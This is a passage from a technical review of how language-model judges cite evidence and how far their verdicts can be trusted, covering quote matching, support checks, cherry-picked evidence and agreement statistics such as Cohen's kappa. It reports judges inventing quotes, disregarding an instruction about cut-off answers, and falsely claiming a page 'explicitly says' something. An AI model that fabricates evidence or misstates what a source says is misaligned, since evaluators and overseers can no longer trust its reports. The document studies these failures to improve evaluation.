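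Anichkov and colleagues checked the quotes a judge model gave to support 1,343 verdicts that an answer had violated a prohibition. An exact search of the answers found 837 of the quotes, or 62.3%. Another 288 failed to match only because the judge had left out the answer's markdown symbols. The judge had shortened or reordered a further 133, and the remaining 85 did not appear in the answer at all.

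| What the matcher accepts | Quotes found | Quotes not found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text only | 837 (62.3%) | 506 (37.7%) |
| Formatting differences as well | 1,125 (83.8%) | 218 (16.2%) |
| Shortened and reordered quotes as well | 1,258 (93.7%) | 85 (6.3%) |

More than a third of the judge's quotes appear to be invented when checked by exact search, but that share is six times smaller with the loosest matching. Before the experiment, Anichkov and colleagues set a target of 95% of quotes found by exact search. The judge fell far short of that target and would have narrowly missed it even with the loosest matching.

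The formatting failures are not evidence about the judge's honesty, and removing markup in step 1 of the algorithm prevents them. The 133 shortened or reordered quotes are harder to classify, because omitting a subordinate clause may be harmless while omitting "not" reverses the meaning. A fair estimate of this judge's rate of bad quotes is therefore between 6.3% and 16.2%, and someone would have to read the 133 quotes to narrow that range.

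If evaluators withdraw verdicts whose quotes fail, the choice of matcher also changes the published false-finding rate. Suppose a judge rules 200 of 1,000 findings false, and the quotes required for those rulings fail as often as they did in TenetBench. With an exact search, evaluators would withdraw about 75 of the 200 rulings, leaving a false-finding rate of 12.5%. With the loosest matcher, they would withdraw about 13, leaving a rate of 18.7% for the same report from the tested model. Evaluators who publish such a rate should also publish the matching rule and the number of verdicts it removed.

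### Quotes that leave words out

In *GRACE*, Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,915 legal questions with reasoned answers, all based on Canadian federal legislation. They told the model that wrote the answers to quote the law character for character, without ellipses. It often joined separate pieces anyway, typically the opening words of a provision and the one subparagraph that applied to the case. A plain search can't match a quote joined this way.

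Lawyers quote statutes this way all the time, and a plain search would have classed these quotes as fabricated. Xu and colleagues therefore sorted quotes into six tiers:

| Tier | What the program finds |
|---|---|
| Exact | The quote is identical to a stretch of the act |
| Normalised | It is identical after the program collapses whitespace and removes markdown emphasis |
| Cleaned | It is identical after the program also removes quotation marks, section notes, final punctuation and similar elements |
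| Assembled | The quote consists of separate fragments, and each appears word for word in the act |
| Partial | At least half of the fragments appear in the act |
| Unsupported | None of the above |

They removed every question with a quote in the last two tiers. They also checked the question-writing model's quotes separately from the answering model's, so they could tell which model had caused a failure.

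A later test in the same paper gives some idea of how many invented quotes get through the looser tiers. Xu and colleagues trained a small model on their data and compared it with the original version on 195 questions. Each model answered once with the statute provided and once without it.

| Model and setting | Quotes | Found by exact or whitespace-normalised search | Found with the looser tiers as well |
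|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, statute supplied | 344 | 68.9% | 80.2% |
| Trained model, from memory | 273 | 15.8% | 16.8% |
| Original model, statute supplied | 57 | 66.7% | 78.9% |
| Original model, from memory | 184 | 3.3% | 3.3% |

Looser matching recovered another 11 or 12 percentage points when the models were given the statute, but one point or none when they quoted from memory and invented most of their quotes. So the extra tiers mostly recover real text that the model has rearranged. Even with the statute, about a fifth of the quotes still failed, so supplying the source doesn't stop invention altogether. These were very small models, though, and a current frontier model would probably do better.

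The assembled tier can accept a quote that means the opposite of its source, a weakness that can't be detected from these rates. For example, a judge could quote the sentence "The treatment did not, in the smaller trial, reduce mortality" by joining "The treatment" to "reduce mortality". Both fragments appear word for word in the source and meet the minimum of two words and eight characters.

Pavlíček and colleagues avoid this by forbidding joined quotes. Their prompt tells the models to copy each passage as one span and submit separate passages as separate quotes. This rule is better for adjudication, where a wrong verdict affects another system's score. GRACE shows that models don't always follow such an instruction, so the program should still handle joined quotes. It can split them at the gap, check each fragment, and restore the missing words before anyone decides whether the passage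 supports the verdict.

### What happens to the verdict when its quote fails

SKEPTHICAL has the simplest policy. One of its components reads the whole paper for numerical errors that its other checks missed, and must attach a verbatim quote to every finding. SKEPTHICAL discards any finding whose quote isn't in the paper. This makes sense for a reviewer, because a discarded finding lowers only the reviewer's own detection rate, but discarding a judge's verdict changes the score of the system being judged.

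Evaluators can downgrade a verdict instead of deleting it. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, applied four rules to the judge's replies. It changed any verdict of "supported" or "refuted" that broke a rule to "not enough information". The rules tested whether the judge's reply was consistent and complete, not whether its quotes were exact. For example, a verdict of "refuted" needed at least one passage that the judge itself had marked as refuting the claim.

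In the main setup, the rules changed 24 of 293 verdicts. Ten went from correct to wrong, five went from wrong to correct, and nine were wrong both before and after. The total number of correct verdicts fell from 220 to 215. All of the net loss came from real-world claims, where correct verdicts fell from 71 to 65.

Most of the damage came from a rule for claims that someone had said something. Certain words in a claim triggered a second model call to check whether the evidence established who had said what and when. The rule withheld ten verdicts, seven of which were right. One of the ten was on the claim that "35% of revenue goes to states", because the program had treated "states" as a verb of speech.

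In five other cases, the judge reached the right answer in its reasoning but entered the wrong label in the verdict field. The rules detected the contradiction but could only replace the verdict with "not enough information". Pavlíček and colleagues point out that deriving the verdict from the judge's assessment of the passages would have given the right answer all five times.

The effect of such rules also varied with the judge. When ten models read identical evidence, similar rules gave one judge four more correct verdicts and a second judge fifteen fewer. The second judge often ruled that a claim was supported while reporting that the evidence covered too little of it, and one rule alone changed fifteen of its verdicts. A rule that works well with one judge may need retesting with another.

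Searching for a quote is much less error-prone than using a rule that recognises verbs of speech, so it should do less harm. But TenetBench's 288 formatting failures show that the search can still reject good evidence. A sensible policy is to return a failed quote to the judge once and ask for an exact one. If the second attempt also fails, the log should record a failed quote rather than an undecidable finding, and keep the original verdict so that evaluators can calculate the rate with and without the rule.

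Checking every intermediate step can lower accuracy and keep a procedure from finishing. One procedure in the companion study broke each claim into linked questions and accepted an answer only if the program found its supporting quote in the source. Across 879 tasks, this procedure failed to complete 154 times, and with one retrieval method its accuracy was 14 to 23 points below that of a single search. Some of those failures came from malformed plans and replies rather than bad quotes. Still, a single check on the final verdict gives the system far fewer chances to fail.

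### Contradictions between two passages

Some findings need more than one quote as evidence. If a tested model reports that the abstract and the methods section give different sample sizes, the judge must quote both. The evidence field should hold a list of quotes, each with its location. When the judge gives "two passages contradict each other" as its reason, the program should require at least two valid quotes from different places.

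The rule for failed quotes also has to change. In Pavlíček and colleagues' procedure, code drops an invalid quote and keeps the finding as long as a valid one remains. But showing a contradiction takes two quotes, so here the verdict should be sent back if either quote fails.

The companion study shows the opposite mistake. In two cases, two passages together supported a claim, and the judge correctly marked each as partial support. The rules required a single passage that supported the claim on its own, so they rejected the correct verdict. A program that checks evidence has to let several passages count together.

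Numbers need extra checks because a judge can quote a passage exactly and still misread the number in it. SKEPTHICAL has two models from different developers extract numerical statements independently. For each statement, the models give the passage, the number exactly as printed, and the kind of check to run, such as adding up a column. A program keeps the statement only if all three match across the two models. Another model then receives the passage and the kind of check, but not the number, and has to identify the number from the passage. SKEPTHICAL runs the calculation only if this number matches the one already extracted.

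This blind rereading would be useful when the judge rules on sums or percentages. It takes one short model call and catches errors such as quoting "398 of 412 participants" but calculating with 389.

Strict rules about numbers can also block obvious conclusions. One claim in Pavlíček and colleagues' fact-checking study was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP. The evidence gave shares of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%, and three models, each judging alone, found the claim false. The multi-role procedure reached no verdict in any of its six configurations. In the case the paper follows in detail, the auditor agreed that the figures refuted the claim, but a rule required the claim to state the period of the comparison, and it didn't. Rules of this sort blocked 6% to 15% of the proposed findings in each configuration, even though the auditor had accepted them.

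### Findings that something is missing

Reviewers often report omissions, such as "the paper does not say how many participants dropped out". The judge can refute a false finding of this kind with one quote, for instance "Twelve participants withdrew before the second visit", but it has nothing to quote when the finding is true.

If every verdict needed a quote, the judge could reject findings that something is missing but could never confirm them. Every correct finding of this type would be recorded as false, undecidable or failed, and reviewers that are good at spotting omissions would lose the most credit.

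The judge can't quote information that is missing, so to confirm an omission it should list the sections it checked, including appendices, and quote the passage that comes closest. If the missing information is how many participants dropped out, that passage might be the sentence giving the number enrolled. A program can then confirm that the quote exists and that the list covers every section heading. It can also search for words such as "withdrew", "attrition" and "lost to follow-up", and send any hits back to the judge. These checks don't prove that the information is missing, but they make a careless confirmation less likely.

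SKEPTHICAL uses a similar list for mathematics. The model that extracts equations must name every numbered equation it leaves out and give a reason. If the list is empty but some equations were not extracted, the extraction runs again.

An omission from the document is different from a gap in the evidence about the world. Pavlíček and colleagues tell their auditor that "missing proof is not a counterfact", so a packet with no evidence that a drug works doesn't show that the drug is useless. Their prompt makes an exception for claims that evidence exists, which the auditor can settle directly with evidence about whether it does. "The paper never reports the dropout rate" is also a claim about what exists, so a thorough search of the paper bears on it directly. But if the finding is "The dropout rate was high" and the paper has no information about dropout, the judge should call the finding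 undecidable.

A judge can't safely conclude that something is absent from an incomplete text. The TenetBench judge was told that if an answer had been cut off, it could still report what was present but had to mark anything apparently absent as unclear. In a later audit, Anichkov and colleagues found that the judge hadn't followed this instruction. Of its 9,450 verdicts, 126 concerned cut-off answers, and 123 of those asserted that something was absent.

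Applying the rule afterwards raised one model's share of unresolved verdicts to 9%, above the preset limit of 5%. A program can usually detect that a text is incomplete, for example from a record that the model hit its output limit. Having the program change the verdicts on incomplete texts is safer than relying on the judge to apply the rule.

TenetBench's quote figures also cover only prohibitions, where the offending words are in the answer. Of the 279 conflicting requests each model received, 130 concerned obligations, which a model can breach by leaving something out. For example, a client statement might combine items that the code requires it to list separately. The 62.3% and 93.7% therefore apply to the violations that are easier to quote.

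### Tables and figures

In text extracted from a table, the numbers often lose their connection to their rows and columns. A quote of "14.2 13.8 15.1" may be exact without showing what the numbers refer to. The judge should give the table number, row label, column heading and value, so that a program can look up the cell in a structured copy of the table. For a finding that a column doesn't add up, the judge should give the whole column as evidence.

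A bare reference to "Table 2" shouldn't count as a quote. Xu and colleagues have a similar rule for statutes. The model that writes the questions must quote the provision itself as evidence, rather than cite a section number or heading.

Figures are harder to check because most of what they show isn't text. A program can check the caption and perhaps the axis labels, but not a statement that the blue line falls after 2020. The judge should quote the caption and record what it read from the image in a separate field marked as unchecked. A person should look at the figure if a finding depends on that reading.

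A program can at least check whether a cited figure or table exists. SKEPTHICAL's instructions include matching every reference to a figure, table or other reported result to the object in the paper, which catches references to things that aren't there. A judge's own references need the same check, and a program can do it with just a list of the paper's captions.

### Long sources

A judge may not be able to read a book or a large collection of documents at once, and even when it can, copying long passages is slow. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) avoids copying altogether. It checks whether statements written by a model follow from the source material. The sources in its tests included 22 books averaging 118,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and 1,479 news articles.

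A program splits the text into sentences and numbers them. If the sentences don't fit into one prompt, the program divides them among several. The model returns the numbers of the sentences that strongly imply that the statement, or part of it, is true or false. The program discards any number that doesn't belong to a sentence and looks up the rest. Because the evidence comes straight from the stored text, the model can't invent or misquote a sentence, and markdown symbols and curly quotation marks no longer cause mismatches.

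A judge that cites a sentence by number can still choose the wrong one. A program can detect an invented quote because it doesn't appear in the document, but a random answer of "sentence 81" will pass if the document has at least 81 sentences. Asking for the sentence's number and its first five or six words would catch most of these errors while keeping the copying short.

Single sentences can also be unclear out of context. Metropolitansky and Larson's example is "He served as its CEO from 2006-2010", which doesn't identify the man or the company. When a selected sentence comes from the original source, their system shows the model the full surrounding passage before asking for a verdict. Exact quotes have the same problem, so the program should always pass on some of the surrounding text.

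Omissions are riskier to judge when a long source is split up, because the judge may overlook the supposedly missing information in one of the parts. VeriTrail labels a statement "Not Fully Supported" if its search selects no sentences. That default is sensible for checking whether the source supports a statement. But when the tested model has reported an omission, an empty result supports its finding, so overlooking a sentence would lead the judge to confirm a false finding. The judge should search every part of the source before confirming an omission, and a second search with different wording is worth the extra computation.

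### Quotes from a conversation

In Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic, one model probes another in a simulated conversation, and a judge scores the transcript without an answer key. The judge cites passages from the transcript to support its scores.

A quote check on a transcript has to establish who wrote the words as well as whether they appear. A transcript contains the probing model's messages, the tested model's replies and often the output of software tools. If the judge quotes the probing model's request to hide a payment as evidence that the tested model proposed hiding it, a search of the whole transcript will find the words and pass the quote. When the verdict concerns what the tested model wrote, the program should search only that model's messages. In TenetBench, Anichkov and colleagues showed the judge both the request and the answer but searched for its quotes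 only in the answer.

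## When the quote is real but does not support the verdict

A string search can show that a quoted passage exists in the source, but not that the passage is enough to prove the verdict. In the earlier example, the judge quoted a footnote about rounding to reject the finding that table 2 does not add up. The quote is exact, so the program accepts it. But suppose the percentages total 94 and the column has six entries, each rounded to a whole number. Rounding can move the total by at most three points, so the footnote could explain a total of 99 but not 94, and the judge is wrong to reject the finding.

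Someone has to read the quote together with the finding to notice that the quote doesn't support the verdict. That reader is often another model, which can also make mistakes.

### Exact quotes that prove only part of a claim

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether each quote appeared in the source and whether it supported the claim. Fourteen models answered 222 clinical questions from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. A model had written the questions from particular sections of the guidelines, so the answers should have been in the text. Every model received the same retrieved sections and had to attach a short, exact quote to each clinical claim.

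To score each answer, a program split it into sentences, and a model picked out the ones that made a clinical claim. The program then checked whether each claim had a quote and whether the quote appeared in the cited section. Finally, a judge (DeepSeek V4 Flash) decided whether the verified quotes supported the claim fully, partly or not at all, or contradicted it. The judge saw only the question, the claim and the quotes.

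| Model | Claims with a verified quote | Claims the quotes fully support | Same, after a new search for quotes | Same, when the prompt asks for quotes that cover every point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% | 88.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% | 30.9% |

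Claude Opus 5 almost never misquoted, but its quotes fully supported little more than a third of its claims. Most of the others had partial support. Of the 401 claims without full support, 347 included something the quote didn't mention. For example, one answer recommended low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quote gave the dose and the purpose but not the starting date.

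The missing evidence was usually elsewhere in what the answering model had read. Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek all of that material and asked it for exact passages that supported the whole claim. It returned them for 316 of the 345 partly supported claims in which Claude Opus 5 had added a detail. That raises the supported share from 37.1% to 85.1%, so much of the gap came from poorly chosen passages. The higher figure is less certain because DeepSeek itself judged whether the new passages were sufficient, and the only further check was a string search.

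The instructions also caused part of the problem. The original prompt asked for a "short" passage. When the researchers asked instead for a passage that supports every point of the claim, the share of claims that were fully supported rose for 13 of the 14 models, and the quotes became about 27% longer. Evaluators should therefore ask a judge for a quote that supports the whole claim rather than a short one. Shorter claims were also easier to support. Among Claude Opus 5's claims with a verified quote, the quotes fully supported 59.3% of those under 25 words but only 28.1% of those with 35 or more, which is another reason to split reports into single findings.

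The 37.1% comes from these models quoting in support of their own answers, so it does not estimate how often a judge's evidence falls short in a ruling on another model's finding. Judges should still show the same kind of failure, especially when they confirm a finding, because their quotes must then support every point in it. A judge can refute a finding by disproving a single point.

Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) provide more direct evidence that judges choose passages poorly. In *LLMs as Assessors*, they had models judge whether Wikipedia articles were relevant to a query and extract the relevant passages. These passages differed considerably from the ones human assessors had already highlighted in the same articles, and the models struggled most when the relevant text was a small part of a long article or was scattered through it. Adjudication often depends on passages like these, since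 a single footnote can settle a finding.

### Evidence that only hints at the verdict

Some quotes are weak because of the kind of evidence they contain. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model trained on patients' medical notes would reveal their diagnoses. GPT-5 judged whether each note generated by this model disclosed a sensitive diagnosis, such as depression or HIV. It also had to copy, word for word, any passage that mentioned the diagnosis, its symptoms or its medications.

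A human annotator labelled 300 of the notes without seeing the judge's rulings. The judge had ruled that 51 of them disclosed the diagnosis, and 19 of those rulings were wrong. It missed no disclosures. In 18 of the 51 cases, the judge had quoted only symptoms. Those 18 rulings account for 15 of the 19 errors. Only three of them (17%) were right, compared with 29 of the other 33 (88%).

A judge can exactly quote a note that records poor sleep and low mood, but those symptoms don't establish that the patient has depression. GPT-5 was also following its prompt, which told it to rule positive if a reader could "reasonably guess" the diagnosis, and not to use "ambiguous" merely because it was uncertain. The annotator counted a note as positive only if it asserted that the patient had the condition. Requiring exact quotes does not correct a prompt that sets the standard of proof too low.

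Ronaghi and colleagues responded by having a person review every positive ruling that rested on symptoms alone. The reviewer reversed 890 of 1,084 rulings on generated notes (82%), close to the 83% of symptom-only rulings that were wrong in the earlier small sample. The judge had also labelled the real patients' records used as the reference, and the reviewer reversed 118 of 186 of those rulings (63%).

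Evaluators can copy this approach if the judge records the kind of evidence behind each verdict. For errors in papers, the kinds might be a direct statement, a calculation from quoted numbers, and an inference from indirect signs. For example, "All analyses followed the registered protocol" is only indirect evidence against a finding that the authors dropped an outcome. A person can check a sample of each kind, then review every verdict of any kind that is often wrong in the sample. This uses the person's time better than spreading the same number of checks evenly. In Ronaghi and colleagues' sample, symptom-only rulings were 6% of the 300 cases but contained most of the false positives.

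### Evidence on the other side

A quote can support the verdict and still mislead when the source also contains equally good evidence against it. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave judges real-world claims and the evidence that fact-checkers had collected. The judges could rule that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models ruled that the evidence refuted the claim, with an average confidence of 0.96.

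Xu calls this error cherry-pick override. On 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, four newer models ruled one way in 21% to 48% of cases. They did so even though the prompt included a long explanation of the conflicting label, three worked examples and an instruction not to reduce mixed evidence to a refutation. When the prompt had only a one-clause description of each label, the rates rose to between 59% and 64%.

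The judges could often identify the conflict when asked about it. In a new conversation, Xu asked whether the evidence contained both substantial support and substantial refutation, and required an exact quote for each. GPT-5.6 Terra quoted both sides for 29 of the 44 claims where it had ruled one way, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. This does not show that the judges took the conflict into account when they ruled.

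A second test comes closer to that. Each judge first listed the evidence for and against the claim, then ruled with that list available. GPT-5.6 Terra still ruled one way on 27 of the conflicting claims, and in 18 of those cases its list included evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 ruled one way on 33, and its list included evidence for the other side in 23 of them.

Listing both sides is also an obvious remedy, so it matters how much it helped.

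| Judge | One-sided rulings on conflicting claims: before → after listing | Wrong "conflicting" rulings on one-sided claims: before → after listing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% → 18.0% | 9.0% → 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.2% → 22.1% | 5.1% → 8.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.3% → 38.9% | 4.0% → 4.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.6% → 25.0% | 18.0% → 13.0% |

Only gpt-oss-120b improved with no measurable downside. For GPT-5.6 Terra, listing removed 17 one-sided rulings on claims with conflicting evidence but added 11 wrong "conflicting" rulings on claims whose evidence pointed one way. Mistral Small 4's changes are small enough to be due to chance.

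The dataset's labels are also uncertain. Two reviewers independently labelled 20 claims and disagreed on every one that either considered truly conflicting. Some of the judges' one-sided rulings may therefore be defensible.

For adjudication, it still seems worth requiring the judge to quote the strongest passage against its verdict as well as the strongest passage for it. The judge should be allowed to answer that it found no passage against the verdict, or it will quote something irrelevant. When it quotes both, it should also explain why one outweighs the other, which may be because the paper later corrects one of them. If the explanation is weak, a person should look at the finding. Recording every such case as undecidable would repeat GPT-5.6 Terra's mistake of seeing conflict where there is none.

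A related precaution for panels is to send a person every finding on which one judge declines to take a side and is outvoted. Xu examined 27 conflicting claims on which the older three-model panel had wrongly ruled one way. This had happened in 13 of them, so the precaution would have caught almost half of the errors. Confidence scores are less help, because the panel's average confidence was almost as high on these errors (0.90) as on correct one-sided rulings (0.93).

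### Passages about the right topic

Judges also reach verdicts when the source doesn't contain the decisive evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues took 300 claims, removed the evidence that fact-checkers had collected, and left only passages written for other claims on related topics. The expected response was to make no decision, but a Qwen judge with 9 billion parameters still decided 43 of the claims, and one with 27 billion decided 21.

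Most of these verdicts, 27 of the 43 and 17 of the 21, matched the fact-checkers'. The models may have remembered the answer, or a passage may have been relevant by luck. An evaluator who compared only the verdicts would have counted these matches as successes.

The larger judge was also too cautious when it had the fact-checkers' evidence, answering "not enough information" for 59 of 105 claims that the evidence supported. It was more reluctant to decide in general, rather than better at telling when the evidence was sufficient. Ruling on insufficient evidence is not confined to small models. The four judges in Xu's study ruled for or against 9% to 29% of the 35 claims whose evidence the dataset labels as insufficient.

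Requiring quotes didn't solve this. Pavlíček and colleagues also ran their multi-role procedure, with its quote check and auditor, on these claims. The procedure still decided 38 claims with the 9B model in every role, and 25 with the 27B model as auditor. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. Two models quoted a passage from an unrelated news story, which described a prank website called React 365 and had only the number in common with the claim. The 9B auditor accepted the quote as proof that the claim was a prank, but the 27B auditor rejected it.

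Evaluators can test their own judge by taking findings that a single passage settles, deleting that passage from the source and asking for a new ruling. The judge should now answer "undecidable". If it gives the same verdict with a different quote, its verdicts probably don't depend on its quotes.

The passages in real adjudications will usually be closer to the subject than React 365, which makes the mistake harder to catch. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested this with legal citations, either replacing the cited case with an unrelated one or keeping the case and changing only the page number. Models then judged whether the cited text supported the legal argument. Across 14 model configurations, they caught 93% to 100% of the wrong cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in lawyers' briefs.

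In one example, the argument included a quoted principle about reading statements in context. The substituted page was about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the page and wrote that it "explicitly says" something like the principle, which it doesn't. GPT-5 gave this kind of justification for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it accepted, so a confident explanation is poor evidence that a quote supports a verdict.

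Verma then added rules to the prompt. The model had to check that any quoted words were on the page and decide whether that page supported the specific point, since relevance to the topic was not enough. The prompt also included an example of a page that was on topic but wrong. With these changes, every model caught more wrong pages but also rejected more valid citations.

| Model, on court opinions | Wrong pages caught: before → after the rules | Valid citations rejected: before → after the rules |
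|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% → 51.5% | 4.1% → 5.1% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% → 68.8% | 11.6% → 16.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% → 77.9% | 11.9% → 36.4% |

Whether that trade is worth making depends on the model and on how common bad quotes are. Suppose 20 of a judge's 100 quotes don't support its verdicts. At GPT-5's rates, the rules would catch about three more of the 20 bad quotes but reject about four more of the 80 good ones. At Claude Opus 4.6's rates, they would catch three more bad quotes and reject only one more good one. At Gemini 2.5 Flash's rates, they would catch four more bad quotes and reject about 20 more good ones.

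These models are no longer the strongest available, and legal analogies may be harder to check than errors in a paper. The labels are also imperfect, since legal analysts agreed with them in only 84% to 88% of cases. The prompt should still include the rule that topical relevance is not support, but evaluators should test it on quotes that support the verdict as well as quotes that don't.

### Have another model check the support

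The judge in *Verifiable by Construction* is a useful template for a separate support check. After the string search, another model receives the finding and the judge's quotes, but not the judge's reasoning, and assesses what the quotes establish.

DeepSeek did this job fairly well. Two of the researchers labelled 70 of its cases without seeing its answers, and both agreed with all 30 of its "fully supported" rulings. Of the 40 cases it ruled less than fully supported, one researcher labelled four as fully supported and the other labelled six that way. DeepSeek therefore erred on the strict side, as its prompt instructed for cases where it couldn't choose between two answers. Thirty cases are too few to rule out an error rate of around 10% among the quotes it passes.

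Other models apply a different standard. Of Claude Opus 5's claims with a verified quote, DeepSeek found 37.8% fully supported and Grok 4.3 found 29.6%. Evaluators who publish the result of a support check should also name the model that did the check.

The checker should judge a quote without seeing which verdict it is meant to support. In Pavlíček and colleagues' procedure, the auditor decides without that information whether the quote supports or refutes the claim, and code compares its answer with the intended one. With the 9B model in every role and the fact-checkers' evidence supplied, 208 of 388 proposed findings passed. Most of the rest failed because the auditor judged that the quotes neither supported nor refuted the claim. Without the fact-checkers' evidence, only 12% passed. The check therefore removes a lot of weak evidence, although React 365 got through.

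Its effect on accuracy was smaller. Replacing the 9B judge's verdicts with those that survived the procedure raised the number of correct verdicts from 186 to 195 out of 300, but also overturned seven that had been right. Asking the same judge five times and taking the majority gave 196, at a similar cost. The advantage of a support check is that it leaves a record a person can inspect, but a correct verdict may still rest on a bad argument. In an earlier experiment by the same group, the procedure corrected three of the judge's verdicts, and two of those corrections relied on faulty reasoning.

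A checker given only the finding and the supporting quote can't detect that the quote was cherry-picked, so it should also receive the strongest opposing passage that the judge found. Its prompt must also state the standard of proof. If the checker had the same instructions as GPT-5 in the privacy study, it would probably accept symptoms as proof of a diagnosis too.

When a quote fails the support check, the verdict may still be right, so it shouldn't be reversed automatically. The judge should get one chance to find better passages, and the new quotes should go through both the string search and the support check. If the new quotes also fail, a person should rule on the finding.

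## Measuring how far the judge can be trusted

Quote checks and support checks test the evidence behind individual verdicts, but they don't measure how often the judge is right. To measure that, evaluators need someone who knows the subject to rule on some of the same findings, so they can compare that person's verdicts with the judge's.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest comparison is percentage agreement, the share of findings on which the judge and the expert give the same verdict. It can mislead badly when almost all findings belong to one class. If 95% of a reviewer's findings are valid, a judge that accepts every finding without reading it will agree with the expert 95% of the time.

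Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

*κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)*

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement. The chance agreement, *pₑ*, is how often the two would agree if each gave verdicts at random but in the same proportions as before. With two possible verdicts, *pₑ* is the product of their shares of "valid" verdicts plus the product of their shares of "false" verdicts. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

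In the table, three imaginary judges each rule on 200 findings, and each agrees with an expert on 90% of them.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings that the expert calls false | 100 of 200 | 10 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
| Both say valid | 90 | 180 | 171 |
| Both say false | 90 | 0 | 9 |
| Judge says valid, expert says false | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Judge says false, expert says valid | 10 | 10 | 19 |
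| Agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 90.5% | 82.4% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.43 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 0% | 90% |

Judge B accepted all ten false findings, so it is useless for catching them. This shows in its kappa, which is about zero, but not in its 90% agreement. However, a low kappa can mean either a poor judge or a lopsided set of findings. Judges A and C are equally good at telling valid findings from false ones, but C's kappa is about half of A's because false findings are rarer in its set.

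Kappa can also be low in real data when raters mostly agree. In an example from *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because 52 of the 53 agreements were "yes". Rebalancing the agreements to 27 "yes" and 26 "no" raised kappa to 0.77. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, one quality rating had a kappa of −0.11 even though 78.6% of the scores matched exactly and none differed by more than a point.

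It's risky to rank judges by kappas from different studies. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found values from 0.59 to 0.88 across ten studies. The judge with 0.59 had 80% raw agreement on data dominated by one rating, so it may be no worse than some judges with higher kappas.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for deliberately lopsided validation sets and instead reports raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. PABAK is not much help in adjudication because it equals 2*pₒ* − 1 when there are two verdicts. That gives 0.80 for all three judges in the table, including the one that caught nothing. Publishing the four counts is more useful because readers can calculate sensitivity, specificity and kappa from them.

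Correlation is another common substitute, but it ignores consistent harshness or leniency. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge whose scores are always about 0.3 points below the human ones on a 0-to-1 scale. Its correlation with the human scores could be 0.95 while its kappa is 0.45.

### Judges agree less when there is no key

Expert time is expensive, so evaluators often report how well several judges agree instead. Agreement doesn't measure accuracy, because judges can share a mistake. If three judges all overlook the footnote that explains table 2, they will all confirm a false finding.

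Giving the same answer twice is also weak evidence that a judge can be trusted, because a judge that always preferred the first of two answers would repeat itself perfectly. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes judges with a repeatability score above 0.95 and a severe bias towards answers in a particular position.

Low agreement is still a useful warning, since judges that contradict each other can't all be right. Zubeldia and colleagues measured agreement separately for their two panels. When the judges decided whether a review had caught a planted error, any two judges' votes correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. When they ruled on general flags from clean papers, for which there is no answer key, the correlations were 0.32 to 0.58. Kappa was almost identical to the correlation in both cases.

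Zubeldia and colleagues attribute the drop to the task, since matching only requires looking findings up in a list of known errors. That is plausible, but class balance could also explain much of the drop. The reviewers caught around two in five planted errors, so the matching votes were fairly balanced, whereas only about 3% of the leading systems' general flags were false.

Suppose two judges each get 2.5% of items wrong, independently. Their votes would correlate at about 0.90 if 40% of the items were detections, but at only 0.52 if 3% of the flags were false. The correlation could therefore drop by this much even if the judges were equally accurate at both tasks. The effect would be smaller if ambiguous flags were grouped with the false ones, because the two classes would be closer in size. Someone could check this using the released voting logs.

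Class balance would not make the verdicts safe to use, though. In that example, each judge is right 97.5% of the time, but about 45% of the findings it rejects are valid. When false findings are rare, even a few wrong rejections make up a large share of all rejections.

The study also has a human check, but only of the matching panel. One of its authors annotated every detection decision for one randomly chosen astrophysics paper, without seeing the panel's verdicts or the names of the reviewing systems. The annotator and the panel agreed on 127 of 132 decisions (96.2%, kappa 0.914). In all five disagreements, the panel credited a detection that the annotator rejected, so the panel's detection rate was 34.8%, compared with 31.1% for the annotator.

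Those figures also show that the panel accepted all 41 detections that the annotator accepted, plus five of the 91 that the annotator rejected. The panel is slightly more lenient than the annotator, which kappa alone wouldn't show. With a single annotator, it's impossible to tell whether the panel or the annotator was wrong in those five cases.

Nobody made the same comparison for the panel that ruled on false positives, even though its judges agreed with one another much less. The published false-positive rates for general flags therefore come from the less tested of the two panels. Anyone copying the design would do better to use most of their human review to check that panel.

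### Why a missing reference answer matters

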